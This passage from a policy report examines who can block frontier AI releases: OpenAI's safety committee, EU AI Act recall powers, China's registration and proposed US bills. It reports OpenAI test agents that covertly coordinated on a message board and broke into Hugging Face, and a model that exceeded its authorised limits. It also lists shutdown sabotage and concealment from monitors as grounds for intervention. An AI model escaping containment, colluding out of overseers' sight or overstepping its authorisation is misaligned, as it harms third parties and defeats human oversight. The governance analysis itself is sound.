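OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A reasonable argument for this clause is that holding back a model achieves less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard.

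In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and says that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. The document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a deployment.

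### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used to sit on the committee that can review his decisions. In September 2024 the company announced that he was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would be its chair. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described it as an independent board committee that company leaders would brief on the safety evaluations for major releases. It listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

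The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected to the plan. In return for not objecting, they obtained a set of commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains the main ones on releases:

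- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the financial interests of shareholders.
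- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the same power to halt releases. It also confirms that the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

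The committee's position is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's. Its power is also harder to remove quietly than an ordinary contractual veto, because OpenAI has to give the California Attorney General advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority and a copy of any material amendment to the contract. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the memorandum. But OpenAI doesn't need the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who disliked a change would have to go to court, possibly after the release in question.

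Outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need the committee's approval under the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The committee's independence also depends on the board it belongs to. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements require OpenAI to designate a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the reorganisation, but after ten months it had not done so. The two directors it had added joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research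 Center. The chair of both boards said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. If he stays off the company's board, he could be the second nonprofit-only director.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had ended up delaying releases on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

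That is more than most corporate safety committees can show, but it is hard to interpret. Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A refusal that stopped an important OpenAI launch would be a better test of that authority.

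The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different problem, because OpenAI staff saw warning signs beforehand but did not call off the tests. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, begins in May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber tests three days later.

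No step in this sequence required permission to release a model, so the power to halt releases did not help. The committee's mandate also covers how OpenAI develops its models, but it could only have intervened if someone had told it about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They depend on the company to notice and report problems.

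The people who do this work inside the company matter for the same reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the formal powers stayed the same, but the people who hold them have a worse supply of evidence.

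### Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI had expected to add one before any model reached that threshold.

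OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned training run. Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until they met new security requirements, while those that already met them continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and set out the safeguards required for it. OpenAI began launching the model the same month.

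Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards instead of drawing on standards written beforehand. OpenAI had written in August that it needed an approach broader than the existing framework. The new measures may well have been good, but a rule that forbids development "until we have specified safeguards" only weakly restrains a company that can specify them after the model is finished.

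GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of an internal stop. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

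This shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of its own test results. The government's review might have missed the problem, because Trump's June order called only for tests of cyber capabilities. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been exceptionally damaging for the company, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without a recent incident. It is also unclear whether the chief executive, the advisory group or the board's committee made the decision, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee could have stopped the release against the chief executive's wishes.

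Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. This closes part of the gap that the attack exposed. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so some could be made without either safety body seeing them.

### Anthropic and the other developers

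Anthropic also leaves the decision to its executives. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff prepared reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Anthropic shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, June 2026) described the policy similarly, as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals, with external review in some cases.

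The trust's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. This gives it influence over who makes release decisions, but it is too slow to stop a particular launch. OpenAI's committee is better placed to stop a dangerous model due out next week, while the trust is better placed to deal with managers who keep making bad decisions, provided the trustees find out about those decisions.

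Anthropic's policy has also become less strict. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on what other companies do, as with OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals.

Google DeepMind and Meta described similar arrangements in their 2025 frameworks, in less detail. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the company could make a model generally available if it had reached one of the company's danger thresholds. At Meta, a leadership group could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework made individual staff members responsible for particular risks. At all three companies,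 the people with the power to refuse a release worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once shared its approval rights with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them widely. Unlike an internal committee, the board gave each company a say over the other's launches.

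At least one launch bypassed the board. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The second case concerned what OpenAI's own directors knew. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

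Nothing in the product itself prevented a partner with a copy of the model from launching it without asking. The directors relied on management to tell them what another body had decided, and they learned the truth only because one of them checked. Publishing each approval and sending it directly to everyone who relies on it would have made both problems much easier to spot.

### The White House Accord

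On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

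The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates for each layer, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026):

| Layer | Task | Date | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Supply evidence |
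| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | 31 December 2026 | Reports and follows up |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Reports |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Oversees; no stated power to refuse |

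None of the four layers has the power to refuse a release. The board committee comes closest, because its duty to see that the company fixes problems could justify asking for a delay. It could require a delay only if the company's own rules allowed it to, as OpenAI's do. For OpenAI, then, the Accord adds little to what the attorneys general had already obtained. The Accord could matter more at a company whose directors have not yet received regular reports on model safety.

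The auditor's position is also weak. Each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The position is weaker still at the start, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. In January, an auditor can tell a company that its controls work as designed without being able to judge whether the design is good enough.

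The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Rivals that gave one another a say over launches would probably face greater legal risk. The Accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense over time.

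In September, Amodei made a separate commitment to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator working alongside the staff could notice something like the agents' message board in May, long before anyone proposed a release. But this access only lets evaluators test models. They could veto a release only if an enforceable contract made their consent a condition of launch. Without such a contract, they would still have influence if they were allowed to publish their findings, since a company would find it awkward to launch a model that its embedded evaluators had publicly called dangerous. Under proposals for the state to license evaluators, their powers would have a different basis.

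### Whether the developer should have the last word

The argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that it sees the evidence first. Wang calls this view "frontier-provider sovereignty" and argues that the developer can stop an irresponsible release whose dangers users could not detect in time, and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. The developer can also intervene in training and internal use, which a review that begins just before release cannot do.

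Wang objects that developers would have "authority without consequence". A developer does not know the laws, contracts and internal rules that apply to each organisation using its model, and does not bear all the consequences if it makes a mistake about that organisation's operations. Wang would therefore let those organisations decide what an AI system may do in their own operations, while accepting strong developer control over frontier capabilities. This division is sensible for everyday business decisions, but it does not help with the release itself, since a bank or hospital cannot protect the public from someone else who uses the same model to attack people.

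The invented example of 100 models used earlier illustrates the conflict of interest over releases. There, the high pass mark was better whenever a false approval (*A*) did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a false refusal (*R*). Suppose that a company bears all the harm from its false refusals, in lost sales, but only a tenth of the harm from its false approvals. Its own losses are then 0.1*A* + 20*R* with the high mark and 0.6*A* + 4*R* with the low one, so it prefers the high mark only if *A* is more than 32 times *R*. If *A* is between 3.2 and 32 times *R*, even an honest and well-informed company that minimised its own losses would choose the low mark when the high one was better. The gap is smaller if users also lose a lot from false refusals, or if lawsuits and lost reputation make the company bear more of the harm from false approvals.

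OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety, a rule meant to remove this bias. The rule is good but difficult to enforce, because a director who gives too much weight to revenue can describe the decision as a judgement about risk. Appointing people with nothing to gain from the launch is more reliable, but they usually know less. OpenAI's advisory group sees the test results, but the chief executive chooses its members. The committee's chair is much freer to say no, but he relies on managers and staff for information.

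The Hugging Face attack also weakens the claim that the developer sees the danger first. OpenAI had the logs and the agents' messages, but according to Not For Private Gain, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. To act early on that evidence, OpenAI needed someone looking at it who had the authority to stop the test.

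## Powers to block a model in the European Union, China and the American states

In the European Union, a developer may release a model without prior approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later restrict it or take it off the market. In China, a public AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the state before it launches. California and the states that followed it mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risks.

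### What European law requires of a developer

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*.

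A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, explains in its overview of the Act. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its release, but the developer does not need permission to release it. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

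The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has sole authority to enforce this part of the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A national regulator cannot use these powers itself, but can ask the Commission to use them if the regulator's own work requires it.

### From a warning to an evaluation

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two years. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, or 31 votes if every seat is filled.

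Unlike a higher approval threshold, requiring more experts to agree to an alert makes a dangerous model more likely to stay on the market. The Commission can act without an alert, which reduces this risk. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer.

The panel depends on the AI Office for much of its evidence. If a third of the members agree, the expert leading a task can ask the office to obtain documents from a developer. The office has two weeks to answer and may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It shows the documents only to that expert and the task's contributors, of whom there are normally two. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would therefore have to vote on confidential evidence they had not seen.

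The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or close the matter. If it asks the panel for more information during that time, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The regulation gives the panel no way to overrule a decision to close an alert.

If the office decides to pursue the matter, it can demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. *Article 92* requires it to consult the member states' board before an evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers' access can include the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what they look for.

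The testers may be outside experts, including members of the panel. The Commission has to consider the experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object if it thinks an expert is not independent.

### From an evaluation to a recall

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach this condition to a recall, so, read literally, it lets the Commission request one without completing an evaluation, provided that the recall is "necessary and appropriate". It does not provide for a vote by the panel or the member states.

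A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The risk of such a large fine makes the request close to an order for most companies, though a developer could still keep its model on sale while contesting the case.

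The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic also negotiated promises in order to end the suspension of Fable 5, but no procedure set out what would be enough.

All this could take months, so the July 2026 regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but the article on interim measures sets no such minimum and does not mention the panel or the board.

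This interim power is the closest thing in the AI Act's rules to a veto before release, and developers could challenge it on at least two grounds. First, a court might find that the Commission gave itself more power than the Act allows. Article 93 provides for requests, whereas the interim power allows orders, and the Commission created it in a regulation meant to set the procedure for evaluations and fines. Second, a developer could argue that a model not yet on the European market cannot have broken rules that apply to models on that market.

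### What the member states can do

The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office consults it before evaluating a model, informs it before acting on an alert, and tells it about any measures that follow. These provisions give the board no vote on whether a model stays on the market, so it can neither prevent nor force a recall. Member states do vote on the approval of some other products in Europe.

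The procedure therefore involves several bodies, but the Commission alone decides. This makes it clear who is responsible and lets the Commission act without persuading 27 governments. It also means that anyone who wants to prevent a recall has to win over only one institution. The American government may press the Commission not to order one, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

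### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

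The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission asked both companies about the incidents and received their replies on 24 November.

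In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. No model is publicly known to have been restricted, withdrawn or recalled under the Act. The planned proceedings could end in fines, but the Commission can request a recall without opening them first.

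The case may also settle how early the Commission can intervene. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers say it does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On that interpretation, the Commission can punish a developer after a model escapes but has little basis for stopping a dangerous test beforehand. KultureGeek points to a possible basis for intervening earlier, the Act's requirement that developers of models with systemic risk assess the risks of developing them.

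The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report on KIRO 7. Christoph had written in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that even fewer outside evaluators were qualified to test them. He cited a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With too few testers, the Commission would have to rely more on what developers tell it, or order a recall on weak evidence.

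### Registration as permission in China

China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. The next year it required generative AI services open to the public to undergo a security assessment and register with the government before deployment. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that regulators then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity with "core socialist values".

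A duty to register becomes a veto if a service cannot legally launch without registration and officials can decline to complete it. They may never have to formally refuse, because leaving the application unfinished also blocks the launch. This can be worse for the developer than a refusal, from which it would at least learn what to change or have a decision to appeal.

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, uses China as a warning against licensing in the United States. He does not say how many services regulators have refused or how long developers wait, so readers cannot tell from his essay how often registration blocks a release. He also describes the original duty both as applying before deployment and as a light requirement after it, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

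The Chinese standard covers both safety and political content, so a model may be refused because it could help someone build a weapon or only because it gave the wrong answer about politics. Even a complete count of refusals would therefore not show how many dangerous models the system had stopped.

Loesel fears that the same could happen in the United States. A government that first asks for protection against cyberattacks could later ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. This risk is a good reason to write down the permitted grounds for refusal and let developers challenge refusals in court. It is a weaker argument against requiring consent at all, because the abuse he describes depends on officials being free to add their own grounds. He would prefer developers to share new models voluntarily with CAISI a few weeks before release. He wrote this in May,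 a month before the suspension of Fable 5 showed how much pressure officials can apply even where review is formally voluntary.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, so that government bodies can check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a response to a dilemma, since legislating too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

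As Tam describes California's law, developers don't need an official's consent to release a model. If an official learned from a disclosure that a model was dangerous, the law would mainly let the official warn others and press the developer to act. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. This suggests that their laws also rely mainly on disclosure, although similar laws can still differ in what officials may do in an emergency.

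Disclosure can still affect a release. A developer that has published its safety rules will find it harder to launch a model that breaks them, and bodies with stronger powers can use the same information. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European Union as well, so evidence that it had departed from the framework could interest the Commission. The states' contribution depends on the quality of the evidence, and Ziosi recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A federal law could displace the state rules altogether.

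### Consent or recall, by one body or several

The number of bodies that must agree has opposite effects before and after a release:

| Arrangement | Example | Effect on false approvals | Effect on false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body must consent before release | China's registration, as Loesel describes it | The body can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, but nobody else catches what it misses | One body's error or political aim is enough to hold back a safe model |
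| Several bodies must consent before release | GPT-5.6, according to reports that Lutnick wanted more agencies to sign off | Fewer, if the bodies notice different dangers | More, because any one of them can hold back a safe model |
| One body can recall a model | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department with Fable 5 | The model can do harm until the body acts, and a recall cannot retrieve published weights | A safe model reaches users first, but one body can wrongly take it away |
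| Several bodies must agree to a recall | None of the laws described here | More, because the model stays available while they disagree | Fewer, because no single body can remove a safe model |

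## American proposals for dividing the power to block

In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce took Fable 5 off the market without needing any other department's agreement, using a law that Congress wrote for exports. By October at least five proposals for a federal power to examine or stop dangerous models had reached Congress:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would license private evaluators and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.
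- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same day, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
- A draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block a release, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Another bill would give a new AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model. Cruz blocked its passage in September.
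- A draft by Anthropic would let only a federal judge suspend a model.

The table compares the first three proposals and Anthropic's draft. The senators had published no text by mid-September and Anthropic pitched its draft privately, so the last two columns are based on press reports.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a block | Secretary of Commerce, with or without an evaluator's referral | Secretary of Homeland Security | The government; the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of precautions | Commerce Department, usually after an evaluator's report |
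| Whose agreement it needs | Nobody's, though the Secretary must consult an under secretary | Nobody's, though the Secretary must consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Under negotiation | A federal judge's |
| Ground | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A model judged unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
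| Proof and burden | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The bill sets no standard and assigns no burden | The developer would have to prove its precautions | Presumably on Commerce, which has to persuade the judge |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | None reported | None reported |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | Petition to Homeland Security, then federal appeals court | Federal court | Presumably the ordinary appeal from a judge's ruling |

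Under both House bills, a developer may launch a model unless an official stops it. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers to deploy a model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no stated power to reject it because they dislike the model, so the requirement is less like China's registration rule than it may sound.

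### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed evaluator. For these companies, a block would usually develop as follows:

1. The evaluator assesses the developer's safety practices at least every six months. Its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
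2. If a model fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. A hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses may preside.
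5. To keep the model suspended after the provisional order ends, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written factual finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

The evaluator gives the government better evidence, but neither a release nor a block requires its consent. The Secretary can ignore a referral or act without one. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would license the evaluators and advise on orders, but the bill explicitly allows the Secretary to act without this official's agreement.

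The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, which protects developers against an official who delays. A Secretary who never answered a request for a hearing could not issue a final order or a second provisional order on the same facts, so the developer could release the model once the first order ended.

Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 could therefore have begun and ended without a judge considering it, although Anthropic would have received the information behind the order and a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under this deferential standard, the judge assesses whether the Secretary's reasoning is sound but does not decide afresh whether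 the model is dangerous.

The Center for American Progress has called for court review and a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act allows court review after a delay but includes no congressional override. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days, but the committees cannot cancel it. To cancel an order, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress cannot avoid this process by giving itself a power to cancel executive decisions without the president's signature.

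The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause addresses the improvised methods used over the summer, but it has two gaps. First, a Secretary could still use export controls and give a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign army, as Lutnick did in his June letter. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Second, the clause would make unauthorised restrictions unenforceable, but this would do little about an informal request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, which was never enforceable.

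Obernolte argues that the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

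Other critics focus on the evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer says third-party audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory review by the government itself, according to the newsletter Amuse on X in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter also warns of a shortage of evaluators, which could leave developers who must hire one facing a wait that only established companies can afford. The bill limits this risk by requiring a licensed evaluator only for very large developers, and by having Congress's auditors report each year on whether there are enough evaluators.

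The evaluators would also face opposing pressures. Because the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, an evaluator mainly afraid of losing its client would report too few dangers. But an evaluator can also lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to act. An evaluator mainly afraid of this would report too many dangers. Evaluators are also immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

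### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut down the whole system. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

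The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

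The first three require no harm, so the Secretary could act on a clear warning sign before anyone was hurt. But an incident only counts if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower because it requires an incident to have already occurred.

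Much could depend on the bill's exception for testing, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cyber test shows. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was still part of structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. A clause ending the exception when a system affects anyone outside the test would settle this.

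The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but can go ahead even if they object. The developer has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the model can eventually be released if a Secretary does not respond. The developer can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so an order could last indefinitely if nobody revisits it.

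As Rep. Lieu's office has said, the bill as written would not affect models with published weights, so it would not protect against the hardest kind of release to undo.

Passing both House bills unchanged would create a conflict. The FRONTIER Act would forbid reading any other law as granting power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A developer that received a shutdown order could therefore argue, during an emergency, that Homeland Security had no power to issue it. A one-sentence cross-reference in the AI Kill Switch Act would solve the problem.

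### The Senate draft and the AI Safety Board

The Senate draft revises a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government could block the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

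Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This would put at least part of the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about its own precautions. But the first developers would have to guess what counted as "reasonable" until officials or courts had applied the term to a few models.

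The main dispute was over who runs the safety tests. Stan reported that Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the government both runs the tests and decides whether to block a release, it no longer depends on evaluators paid by developers, but nobody outside the government checks the result before the case reaches court.

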